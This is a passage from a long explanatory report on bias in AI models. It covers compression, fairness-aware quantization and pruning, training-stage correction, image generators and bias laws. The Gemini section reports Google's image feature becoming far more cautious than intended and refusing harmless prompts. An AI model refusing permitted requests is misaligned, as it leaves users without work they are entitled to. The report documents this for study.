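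Further training of the language model with LoRA, which adds a small number of trainable weights, reduced errors for every group. Errors fell proportionally more for Asian speakers than for Black speakers, so the ratio of Black to Asian speakers' error rates grew.

### Why compression sometimes seems to reduce bias

A damaged model can look fairer on CrowS-Pairs and RedditBias, because a model that can no longer tell the two sentences in a pair apart will score close to 50, which counts as parity. The 3-bit Llama model moved towards parity on RedditBias, but its MMLU score fell by a third and its BBQ bias more than tripled.

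*Debias-SparseGPT* (Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues, 2026) used SparseGPT, a standard pruning method, to remove two of every four weights from Qwen2.5 7B. The model's CrowS-Pairs score improved from 60.8 to 57.6, but its perplexity more than doubled. UnQover's questions, like BBQ's ambiguous ones, can't be answered from the story, and the share that the model correctly left unanswered fell from 73.2% to 28.5%.

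Damage from compression can also raise the score on such a test. Removing half of the weights without that fixed pattern raised the share of UnQover questions the model left unanswered to 78.4% and lowered its MMLU score by 6.5 points. As with *Melange*, a higher score may only mean that the model declines to answer more often.

Some disagreement between studies reflects real differences between models. *Does Compression Exacerbate Large Language Models' Social Bias?* compared pruning, quantization and distillation in Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral models, and found that the effect on bias depended on the model. *You Never Know* (2024) found that quantization had inconsistent effects in vision-language models too.

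### Adding fairness to the compression step

GPTQ, a common quantization method, rounds a layer's weights column by column and adjusts the remaining ones to keep the layer's output as close as possible to the original. Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin (2025), in *Fair-GPTQ*, add a fairness term, so that the method minimises

‖WX₀ − W′X₀‖² + ‖WX₁ − W′X₁‖² + α‖W′(X₀ − X₁)‖²

W holds the original weights and W′ the rounded ones. X₀ and X₁ are the layer's inputs for a stereotyped sentence and its counterpart, such as "He is good at math" and "She is good at math". The first two terms keep the outputs accurate. The last term shrinks the difference between the layer's outputs for the two sentences, and α sets the strength of that term.

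Debias-SparseGPT applies a related idea to pruning, but its extra term is ‖W(X₀ − X₁) − W′(X₀ − X₁)‖². This term penalizes changes to the original model's difference between the outputs for X₀ and X₁, instead of shrinking that difference. The table gives the share of UnQover questions that each model correctly left unanswered.

| Model and method | Original | Ordinary compression | With fairness term | Perplexity, ordinary → fair |
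|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct, Fair-GPTQ | 35.6% | 33.3% | 58.9% | 5.88 → 6.29 |
| Mistral 7B base, Fair-GPTQ | 24.9% | 27.6% | 26.7% | 5.65 → 6.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Fair-GPTQ | 30.1% | 14.0% | 26.7% | 7.37 → 7.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Debias-SparseGPT (1 in 4 weights removed) | 30.1% | 35.6% | 60.5% | 8.17 → 8.19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Debias-SparseGPT (2 in 4 weights removed) | 73.2% | 28.5% | 24.9% | 15.89 → 16.17 |

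Debias-SparseGPT's gains are large in some models and absent in others. With heavy pruning, it at first did worse than the ordinary method. Adding general dialogues to the calibration data raised its score to 47.3%, compared with 42.5% for ordinary pruning with the same data.

Llama's result with Debias-SparseGPT is puzzling because the method is designed only to preserve the original model's behaviour, yet the pruned model left twice as many questions unanswered. It may have become more likely to decline questions in general, which UnQover can't test. There is some evidence that random damage doesn't explain Fair-GPTQ's reduction in bias, because calibrating with unrelated sentence pairs didn't reduce it. But on BBQ questions that have an answer, Fair-GPTQ increased bias about disability and race in one model while reducing it for nationality, gender and religion.

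Neither method slows the finished model, but both lose some accuracy and require careful tuning and paired sentences, which were all in English in these experiments. Fair-GPTQ lowered Mistral 7B Instruct's score on a school science test from 78.5% to 75.1%. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.25 increased the model's UnQover score to 75.5%, but at 0.5 the score dropped to 39.5%. Both studies used dense models, so the methods remain untested on MoEs. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) proposes storing the weights that matter most for fairness and safety at higher precision, which reduces the memory savings.

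### Which tests to repeat

An auditor should repeat the main bias tests on every version users receive, since one model may come in 8-bit, 4-bit and 3-bit forms. The auditor should compare the answers to each question, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the total. Running the original model twice shows how many answers would change even without compression.

For tests like BBQ, the auditor should report stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and "unknown" answers separately, and include questions whose context gives the answer. This helps show whether the compressed model stereotypes more, guesses more or refuses more. The auditor should also report general ability alongside bias, because a drop in both suggests that compression damaged the model rather than made it fairer. Open-ended tasks should be repeated too, since the probabilities a model assigns to stereotyped and anti-stereotyped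 sentences can become more equal while its generated answers get worse.

An auditor should check the compressed model's accuracy for each group, especially the one that had the most errors before compression. If developers have removed or merged experts, the auditor should test writing as well as comprehension in every supported language, and ask which languages the calibration data contained. For an image generator, running the original and compressed versions with the same prompts and starting noise would show directly whether compression changes who appears in the images.

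## When in development should bias be tested and corrected?

Developers should test for bias at every stage, but the best stage for correcting it depends on the kind of bias. The argument for correcting it early is that models acquire their biases from pretraining data, that later corrections are shallow or cause new errors, and that early changes cost less. The evidence for the first claim is good. The second is true of only some corrections, and the third mostly holds only before a large training run begins.

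### Stereotypes form early in pretraining

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested more than 780 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). In OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, stereotype preference on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet rose most steeply in the first 7% of pretraining, as the model learned basic language skills. After that, overall scores changed little, even in post-training.

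The researchers also counted how often the words in each test sentence occur together in a sample of the training text. If "Italy" appears with "lazy" more often than with "diligent", after allowing for how common each word is, the text favours the stereotype. Models tended to have stronger stereotypes where the text favoured them more strongly. This correlation was absent before training but significant from step 2,000 onward in both model families tested.

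The later plateau doesn't prove that stereotypes become permanent. If the mix of text stays the same throughout pretraining, training doesn't push the model to unlearn an association that still helps it predict the next word. A better test would be to change the data partway through and measure how far the bias moves.

The fact that bias forms early does not mean that developers know how to prevent it. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models of the same size trained on different data. As the share of one web dataset rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points, the StereoSet scores were 61.0, 61.8, 61.4, 63.5 and 61.9. Keeping only the top 10% of documents ranked by a quality filter raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one collection of text and lowered it by 1.9 points for another. Removing Reddit brought gender scores closer to parity on both tests but moved race scores in opposite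 directions.

Some of these differences may be noise. The scores of ten smaller models that differed only in their random starting values had a standard deviation of 1.2 points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.8 on StereoSet. The models' scores for physical appearance spanned 19 points. A developer who trained each candidate model once and chose the least biased might be choosing one that scored well by chance.

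### What ordinary post-training changes

Yahia and colleagues tested whether post-training alters a stereotype inside the model. They added noise to the word that names the group, such as "Italy", which weakens the model's preference for the stereotyped sentence. They then restored the original activity at one word position in one layer, much as in the layer-replacement test of LLaVA, and calculated how much of the preference returned. The same positions mattered before and after post-training in all three model families tested. Activity copied from the base model into the post-trained one, or the other way round, restored the preference about as well as the model's own activity.

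*Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for Olmo 3. The distribution of bias-related neurons across layers barely changed over eight post-training checkpoints. The paper suggests that pretraining created the pattern, but this is an inference because it didn't examine pretraining checkpoints. A bias could also weaken without moving to other neurons. Yahia and colleagues did measure strength, and found modest changes in both directions. The preference for stereotypes about professions rose by 14% in OLMo 2 and fell by 9% in Llama 3.2.

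They conclude that effective debiasing requires intervention during pretraining. However, they examined only general-purpose post-training, so the small changes they found don't show what post-training designed to remove stereotypes could achieve.

Post-training can also change what a model writes much more than it changes these scores. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had four successive versions of OLMo 3 7B write stories about people in 15 occupations. When the prompt did not specify gender, the odds of a female character rose at each stage. The last column converts the odds into percentages, assuming that half of the base model's characters were female.

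| Version | Odds of a woman, relative to base model | 95% interval | Women, if the base model had 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 2.31 | 1.72–3.11 | 70% |
| After training on preferred and rejected answers | 2.77 | 1.65–4.65 | 73% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 3.14 | 2.14–4.62 | 76% |

The intervals overlap so much that only the difference from the base model is clear. Part of that difference may come from the prompts, because the base model received text to continue and the later versions received an instruction.

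Occupational stereotypes persisted. Across all four versions, the odds that the models wrote about a woman were about eight times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and carpenters were almost always men. For all but the most male-dominated jobs, the models wrote about women more often than US labour statistics would predict, and post-training widened the gap. The fine-tuning data don't explain this, because they contain only 7.7% more female words than male ones and mostly associate the 15 occupations with men.

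When the prompt stated the person's gender, the base model's stories about women were slightly more varied in content than its stories about men. Post-training reversed this difference by making stories about men considerably more varied while adding little or no variety to those about women. A developer who tested only the final model might have blamed the pretraining data for a problem that arose in post-training.

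Instructions in the prompt are another way to correct bias late, but they are unreliable. *Bias after Prompting* (2025), by researchers at Apple, found that models' biases before and after prompting were strongly correlated, at 0.94 or more for gender in a pronoun task. Prompting could still have reduced the biases, because a correlation doesn't measure their size. But none of the debiasing prompts tested worked consistently across models, tasks and groups.

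### The older debate about upstream and downstream fixes

Researchers call a bias correction "upstream" if they make it before adapting a model to a task, and "downstream" if they make it during or after. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Barbieri and colleagues, 2021) reported that upstream corrections could carry over to later tasks.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, found that reducing bias in RoBERTa, an older model for analysing text, did little to reduce bias in a classifier built from it. They removed directions related to gender from the model's numerical representations of words, then trained it to identify people's occupations from online biographies. The removal made the pretrained model less biased, but the finished classifier still recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often when their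 biographies used "he" as when they used "she". A version without pretraining had similar disparities, which suggests that the biographies were the main cause.

Yet correcting the biographies didn't work either. Steed and colleagues discarded some until each occupation had equal numbers of "he" and "she" biographies, but the pretrained model's disparities hardly changed. They point out that balancing the numbers doesn't change the wording used to describe each person. Biographies of male and female surgeons might still describe them differently, for example. Their upstream correction edited an already pretrained model, so the experiment doesn't show what effect different pretraining data would have had.

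Downstream correction was more successful in image classifiers. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) trained models to detect bags under people's eyes in celebrity photographs. Women made up 20% of the people with this feature in the test set. They varied that share in the 1,024 training photographs. The table gives results for MoCo, a pretrained model, with accuracy measured as AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

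| Women among people with eye bags, training set | Accuracy (AUC) | Extra false alarms for men |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 46 points |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 points |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 points |

Another of their experiments compared changing the pretraining data with changing the fine-tuning data more directly. They fine-tuned image models on 128 pictures of everyday objects, 10% of which came from Dollar Street, a collection from households in many countries. A model pretrained on ImageNet, whose pictures come mostly from richer regions, identified 8.4% of the Dollar Street test objects, while one pretrained on a more geographically diverse collection identified 13.1%. When the researchers replaced about 13 of the other fine-tuning pictures with more from Dollar Street, the ImageNet model reached 21.7%. All the accuracies are low, and the other model might also have improved with the same pictures.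 Still, this small change to the fine-tuning data raised accuracy more than switching to the more diverse pretraining set did.

These models were small classifiers, and each picture had a correct label. Wang and Russakovsky caution that stereotypes may carry over differently. A request for "an engineer" has no correct gender for a developer to put in the training labels.

A developer can also change what fine-tuning optimises. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a rare group has little influence. If 95% of sentences have an error of 1 and the other 5% have an error of 3, the average is only 1.1. Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026), in *Robust Debias*, build on methods that minimise the error of the worst-performing group, which is 3 here:

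minimise maxᵍ (average error for group g)

They report substantially less bias in BERT-type models, which are related to RoBERTa, with little loss of performance. Their groups are kinds of sentences, such as those that mention gender or religion. A model could make equal errors on these two kinds of sentences and still treat women and men unequally.

### Correcting models that both read and draw

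Some newer models both answer questions about pictures and generate them. In *On Fairness of Unified Multimodal Large Language Model for Image Generation*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried several late corrections on one such model, VILA-U. They used another generator to make 10,000 pictures of people at work for each of six gender and racial groups. They then trained one version of VILA-U to produce text from these pictures, and another to respond to neutral prompts such as "a photo of a nurse" with pictures of people from different groups.

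The researchers tested each version on 50 other occupation prompts, with 160 pictures per prompt. The gender gap is the difference between the shares of men and women, so 0 means equal numbers and 1 means everyone pictured is the same gender. With 160 pictures, a balanced generator would still score about 0.06 by chance. The corrections in the table targeted only gender.

| Correction | Gender gap | Equivalent split | Race gap |
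|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 94.5–5.5 | 0.48 |
| Prompt that asks for diversity | 0.56 | 78–22 | 0.49 |
| Training from pictures to text | 0.83 | 91.5–8.5 | 0.42 |
| Training from text to pictures | 0.27 | 63.5–36.5 | 0.51 |
| Text to pictures, plus balanced preference | 0.25 | 62.5–37.5 | 0.50 |

Training the model to interpret pictures had little effect on what it drew, so developers can't assume that a fix for one ability will extend to the other. Training it to draw balanced pictures worked much better than a prompt, which is good evidence that a late correction can have a large effect. But training aimed at gender left the race gap in place, and a separate run aimed at race reduced the race gap to 0.23 while the gender gap remained at 0.83.

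The "balanced preference" step penalises the model for finding a picture of one group more likely than a picture of another:

penalty = log[1 + (r / (1 + r) − ½)²]

where r is the ratio of the two pictures' odds. At r = 1 the penalty is zero, and at r = 4 it is 0.086. This step added little to ordinary training on the balanced pictures. It reduced the gender gap only from 0.27 to 0.25, and in the run aimed at race, the result was slightly worse with it (0.26 compared with 0.23). An automated image-quality score also fell from 0.84 to 0.77 with either kind of gender training. In a second model, TokenFlow, fine-tuning reduced the gender gap from 0.84 to 0.55.

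Liu and colleagues tested only occupations, so their results don't show whether the correction extends to other subjects or whether the model still draws the right people when a prompt requires a particular group.

The design of a multimodal generative model may limit what better data can achieve. In *Fair in Mind, Fair in Action?*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined seven of these models and looked inside two. In BLIP3-o, they traced most of the bias in generated pictures to the layer that connects the language model to the image decoder. In Harmon, they traced it to the decoder, where bias grew rapidly in the first ten generation steps. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, attributed VILA-U's bias mainly to its language model. None of these findings comes from replacing the suspected part and testing the model again.

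### Gemini in February 2024

The best-known failure of a bias correction occurred in Google's Gemini app. In early February 2024, Google added a feature for generating pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a Google senior vice president, later explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024).

The feature used an existing image model, Imagen 2. Google had tuned the feature to avoid problems seen in earlier generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures and depictions of real people. It also wanted the feature to work well for users around the world. Google intended the feature to show a range of people when someone asked for football players or a person walking a dog, but to follow the request exactly when someone asked for "a white veterinarian with a dog" or for people in a particular historical setting.

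According to Raghavan, the tuning for variety didn't account for requests where variety was clearly wrong. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users were outraged by pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings. Raghavan says the model also became far more cautious over time than Google intended, and refused some harmless prompts. Users complained that it wouldn't draw white people, but Raghavan denied that Google had wanted it to refuse pictures of any group.

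By 22 February, Google had paused the feature, as Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*. Critics, including Elon Musk, were calling the company "woke". Raghavan wrote the next day that Google had turned off only the generation of people, and promised extensive testing before turning it back on.

It is unclear from the account whether Google changed the model's weights, the users' prompts or both. The account also includes no error rates, so readers can't tell from it how common the bad pictures were. But Google built the correction for the app's feature, so an audit of Imagen 2 alone might have missed the problem. A better test would use neutral prompts, prompts that name a group, and prompts whose setting determines who should appear, and would count the refusals for each kind.

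### Rewriting the prompt

A service can diversify its pictures without retraining the generator by adding words to users' prompts. Suppose a generator draws women in 10% of its pictures of engineers. If the service adds "female" to half of the prompts for engineers and "male" to the other half, and the pictures match the prompts, the share of women rises to 50%. If the service adds these words, still split evenly, to only half of the prompts, the share is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10%, or 30%.

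This method requires few resources and is easy to adjust, but it doesn't change the generator's defaults. Without the rewriting step, the generator again produces 10% women. The service also needs to recognise prompts that already determine who should appear, such as a request for a Viking, or it will add a random ethnicity to them.

A general request for diversity gives less control. A generator that makes each picture separately has no information about the others, so it may produce the same kind of person every time it is asked for diversity. Something like this may have happened in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025), which tested five generators on pictures of chief executives, nurses, software engineers, teachers and athletes, first with neutral prompts and then with "controlled" prompts that explicitly encouraged diversity. Each generator made ten pictures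 per prompt, and human annotators labelled them.

The table averages the published results over the five occupations. The first measure is how far the share of women is from 50%. Even a perfectly balanced generator would be off by about 12 percentage points on average, because ten pictures is a small sample. The second measure is the share of white people among those labelled Asian, Black or white.

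| Generator | Distance from 50% women, neutral → controlled | White people, neutral → controlled |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 22 → 30 points | 4% → 16% |
| Imagen 4 | 32 → 38 points | 66% → 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 31 → 30 points | 76% → 42% |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 50 → 36 points | 66% → 0% |
| Grok-2 Image | 50 → 48 points | 68% → 8% |

Only Stable Diffusion moved clearly closer to equal numbers of men and women, but its images no longer included any white people. Grok-2 Image showed the clearest overcorrection on gender. Its images of chief executives and software engineers went from all men to all women, so it ended up almost as far from balance as before. On race, FLUX.1-dev came closest to equal shares of the three groups, which would be 33% each.

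DALL-E 3's racial mix changed little except for chief executives, and the model still drew mostly Asian people. Its gender mix changed for two jobs, with women rising from 70% to 100% of chief executives and from 60% to 100% of software engineers. Each percentage is a rough estimate because there were so few pictures, but chance can't plausibly explain a change from no women to all women. The same instruction can correct one generator, overcorrect another and do almost nothing in a third, so developers need to test it on each model separately.

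### Is early correction cheaper?

Nobody appears to have measured how much work it takes to correct the same bias at different stages. Changing the data mix may require little extra computation before pretraining, but afterwards it means training the model again. Wang and Russakovsky argue that curating a fine-tuning set takes far less effort than changing a massive pretraining set, and Liu and colleagues needed to train only a small number of added weights.

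Early correction could still take less work overall if many products share one base model. If one early correction takes as much work as ten late ones, it saves work from the eleventh product onward. This assumes that the correction survives each product's own training, which the upstream correction by Steed and colleagues did not. The case for early attention is stronger for design choices, such as the number of experts or the connection to an image decoder, because they are hard to change in a finished model.

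### When to test and when to correct

Testing early helps show which stage caused a bias, even if the developer plans to correct it later. Developers also need to test late, even after a successful early correction, because post-training, prompt rewriting and compression can all change the result. They should use the same core tests throughout so the results are comparable, and reserve some prompts for the final check that are not used in any correction step.

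Some bias tests only work later in training. Yahia and colleagues found that early checkpoints often couldn't give a valid answer to BBQ questions, even when shown five worked examples. At that stage, developers have to rely on the probabilities the model assigns to sentences. They can test stories, answers and pictures once the model can produce them.

The right stage to correct a bias depends on its cause. If a language or group is nearly absent from the training data, the developer needs to add material, either to the original data or during continued pretraining. If an image generator draws only men as engineers, training on balanced pictures can help even late in development. If a classifier makes more errors for one group in a particular task, that task's fine-tuning data are a good place to start.

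| Stage | What developers can measure | What they can still change | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data selection | Who appears, with which words, and whom the filters remove | Sources, filters, captions, share of each language | Strong that bias follows the data; weak that any particular data mix reduces stereotypes |
| Architecture and routing | Accuracy and expert use by language and modality, in small trial models | Experts, load balancing, connections between components | Moderate for small gains in rare languages; weak for stereotypes, which FARE's rerouting barely changed |
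| Pretraining checkpoints | Sentence preferences, prediction loss by language, variation between runs | The remaining training data | Strong that stereotypes form early; weak on correcting them partway through |
| Post-training | Answers, stories and pictures after each step | Example answers, balanced pictures, data reweighting, training objective | Moderate: large gains in a few models, with side effects |
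| Release | The exact product, including compression, prompt rewriting and refusals | Prompt rules, filters, numerical precision, the release decision | Strong that late changes can alter bias; mixed for prompts as a correction |
| Use | Complaints, errors by group in real tasks, results of repeated audits | Instructions, task-specific fine-tuning, withdrawal of a feature | Moderate for fine-tuning image classifiers; weak for generative models in everyday use |

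## What do laws, standards and developers require and report?

The EU requires some developers to look for bias in their data. New York City requires some employers to publish hiring statistics, and the US government asks its suppliers for evidence of political neutrality. None of these rules sets a bias score that a generative model must reach. They also define bias differently, so one authority may question a correction made for another.

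### The EU's data rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act regulates systems mainly by their use. A system that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness is high-risk, and so are certain safety components of products. A tool that illustrates blog posts normally isn't high-risk, even if it runs on the same model as a system that is.

The Act's main bias duty falls on the provider, the company that puts a high-risk system on the market. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Providers must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases. The data must be "sufficiently representative" and suit the people and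 setting for which the system is intended. The binding text requires the data to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible", a qualification missing from a summary on the same page.

Article 10 doesn't specify which groups to compare, how to measure bias or what gap is acceptable. It also concerns datasets, so it doesn't directly cover bias that compression or a hidden prompt introduces later. The Act's rules on accuracy and risk management may cover that bias.

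Many providers will build on another company's model and never see its pretraining data. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, requires suppliers of models and components to agree in writing to give providers the information and technical access they need to comply. Many free and open-source components are exempt, but general-purpose models are not. The clause doesn't specify whether that access includes pretraining data or routing logs.

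The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards that explain how to comply were late.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Wider permission to use sensitive data against bias | 27 July 2026 |
| Duties for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

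If a high-risk system is already on the market when the duties for it begin, they apply only if its design later changes significantly. A company could therefore release a hiring tool in November 2027 and not have to comply with Article 10 unless it later changed the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

### Sensitive data as a tool for finding bias

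A developer needs to know speakers' ethnicity to find out whether a speech recogniser makes more errors for one ethnic group. EU data protection law prohibits using data on ethnicity, health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. The original AI Act made an exception for work on bias by providers of high-risk systems. The new Article 4a extends it to companies that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of all other AI systems and models.

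The company may use these data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, are inadequate for the purpose. It must limit re-use, pseudonymise and secure the data, and restrict access to authorised people. It may not pass the data to other parties. It must record why it needed the data and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

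In January 2026, EU data protection authorities recommended allowing the practice only where strictly necessary and with robust safeguards, according to the National Law Review. The final text applies the strict necessity requirement to everyone who relies on the exception.

For general-purpose models, Article 4a is only a permission, and the extension "does not create any obligation" to look for bias. It changes little for gender and age, which aren't among the specially protected categories, or for audits that count faces in generated pictures, since those people don't exist. It matters most for tests on real speakers, patients or applicants, where the ban on sharing could hinder independent audits. Read literally, the ban would prevent a company from giving the data to an outside auditor.

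### General-purpose models in the EU

Developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and become part of many products, have had separate duties under the Act since 2 August 2025 (European Commission, 2025). The main duty that concerns bias is documentation. *Annex XI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists what the documentation must include, such as the model's architecture, number of parameters, input and output modalities, sources of training data and, "where applicable", methods to detect identifiable biases.

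Regulators could learn from this documentation whether a closed model contains experts, but developers provide it to authorities on request and don't have to publish it. The list of required information includes methods for detecting bias in the data but not the results of bias tests on the finished model, and it doesn't mention routing. Developers of free and open-source models with public weights are exempt from this documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk.

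Developers of models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones with the widest effects, must also document evaluation results and any adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke failures. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes large-scale harm to fundamental rights, so widespread discrimination could qualify. But the list of required documentation doesn't specify which social groups the tests must cover, or require separate tests for text, images and sound.

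### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to automated tools that score, rank or recommend candidates and substantially assist or replace a human decision. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and a summary of the results is public. The law could cover a language model that ranks CVs but would not cover one that only drafts job advertisements.

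For the city, bias is a matter of outcomes. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, explain that auditors must report an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of the two:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Federal agencies have long used a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The required audit does not cover age or disability.

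The ratio does not account for sample size. With 100 applicants in each group, a gap of ten points or more would arise by chance about 15% of the time. With 10,000 in each group, selection rates of 50% and 45% would give a ratio of 0.9, which looks acceptable even though the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

For tools that give scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median, but the employer may use a different cutoff. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median. The audit reports a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants and 15 of them are men, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 5/15, or 0.33.

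Gerchick and colleagues searched for every audit published up to early November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report said more than 98% used applicant-tracking software. Not all of that software falls under the law, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation, a problem that Wright and colleagues called "null compliance" in an earlier study.

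Just over half of the audits (53%) contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. A few low ratios will occur by chance, because one audit can cover more than a dozen groups, some of them small. The quality of the data is a bigger concern. Some auditors used made-up applicants with randomly generated scores, which provide no information about the tool. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing.

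To show how much missing data could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated a range for each group's selection rate:

lowest rate = selected / (known applicants + missing applicants)

highest rate = (selected + missing applicants) / (known applicants + missing applicants)

Suppose a tool selected 40 of the 100 applicants known to belong to a group, another 50 applicants have no recorded race, and the best-performing group's selection rate is 50%. The published ratio is 0.8, but the group's true rate could be anywhere from 27% to 60%, which gives a ratio between 0.53 and 1.2. By this method, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. The method assumes that all the applicants with no recorded race belong to one group, which is unlikely. If they had the same demographic mix as the other applicants, the share of ratios that could be below 0.8 would be 28%.

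Enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 has been weak. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called it "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The review covered the law's first two years. The city had checked 32 companies and found one problem, whereas state auditors found at least 17, according to the vendor blog *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The city had received only two complaints, but few applicants can tell when a tool has scored them unfairly. DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement, describes the city's planned changes in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

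### Colorado's retreat

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have gone further than New York's law. It would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and included risk management programmes and annual impact assessments. The state replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and it applies from 1 January 2027, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

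Colorado's new law covers automated technology used in "consequential decisions" and drops the duty to prevent discrimination, though discrimination remains illegal under older laws. Companies still have to inform people and keep records, and the attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape* adds that courts can divide liability between the developer and the company using the system according to each one's fault.

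Critics of the 2024 law argued that its duties would stifle innovation, but the privacy group EPIC objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the state removed important safety and testing requirements. The old law would have made companies look for discrimination before anyone complained. Under the new one, a person who suspects discrimination may have to prove it afterwards, using whatever the company has disclosed.

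### Ideological neutrality in federal purchasing

In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which defines bias differently for language models the US government buys. *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (Crowell & Moring, 2025) reports that the order names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" among the ideological biases and social agendas it aims to exclude. One of the order's examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures. Google's Gemini became known for this kind of failure in 2024.

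In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Vought (2025) told agencies how to apply the order. Models must be truthful, which includes being historically accurate and indicating uncertainty. They must also be ideologically neutral, so developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) passed these requirements on to its contracting staff.

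The memo requires agencies to request a model, system or data card, a usage policy, instructions for users and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies may also request the developer's bias evaluations, for example with pairs of prompts on political topics, and scores on ambiguous and straightforward questions. These two question types resemble those in BBQ, but the memo sets no passing score and doesn't require comparisons between social groups. For image, voice and multimodal generators, agencies should follow the guidance "where practicable". The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

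Truthfulness is a good standard when a request has a correct answer, such as a picture of a particular historical army, but it doesn't determine whom a generator should draw for "a chief executive". That choice depends on the reference value, and keeping the model's default is also a choice.

Agencies may also ask about changes a developer made to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal one. Read literally, this covers the EU, New York City and Colorado. A developer that rebalanced its data because of Article 10 might therefore have to report the change to a US agency, although the memo doesn't say that the change would break its principles.

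| Authority | What it treats as bias | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Bias in data that could harm health, safety or rights, or lead to illegal discrimination | Examining the data and mitigating the bias |
| New York City | Unequal selection or scoring rates by sex and race | An annual independent audit with a public summary |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Discrimination that existing law prohibits | Disclosure and record-keeping |
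| US federal purchasing | Untruthful answers and built-in ideological judgements | Documentation and contract terms |

### What the voluntary standards add

The US standards institute NIST published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. The framework lists managing harmful bias as a characteristic of trustworthy AI and distinguishes between systemic bias in institutions, statistical bias in data and models, and bias in human judgement. NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI suggests using tests such as BBQ and WinoGender and comparing performance between groups. It also mentions image generators that underrepresent women and racial minorities in prestigious jobs. The White House's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 called for removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's framework.

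The international report ISO/IEC TR 24027, from 2021, describes sources of bias and measures such as equalized odds, but it sets no requirements. ISO/IEC TS 12791, from 2024, covers how to treat bias in models that pick a category (classification) or estimate a number (regression), so it largely excludes generated stories and pictures. IEEE 7003, also from 2024, calls for organisations to keep a "bias profile" that records their decisions about affected groups, data and risks throughout a system's life.

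None of these documents appears to include a test for uneven routing between experts or a common procedure for comparing the same bias across text, pictures and speech. An organisation could follow them all and still not discover that its model relies on only a few experts to process a rare language.

### What developers report

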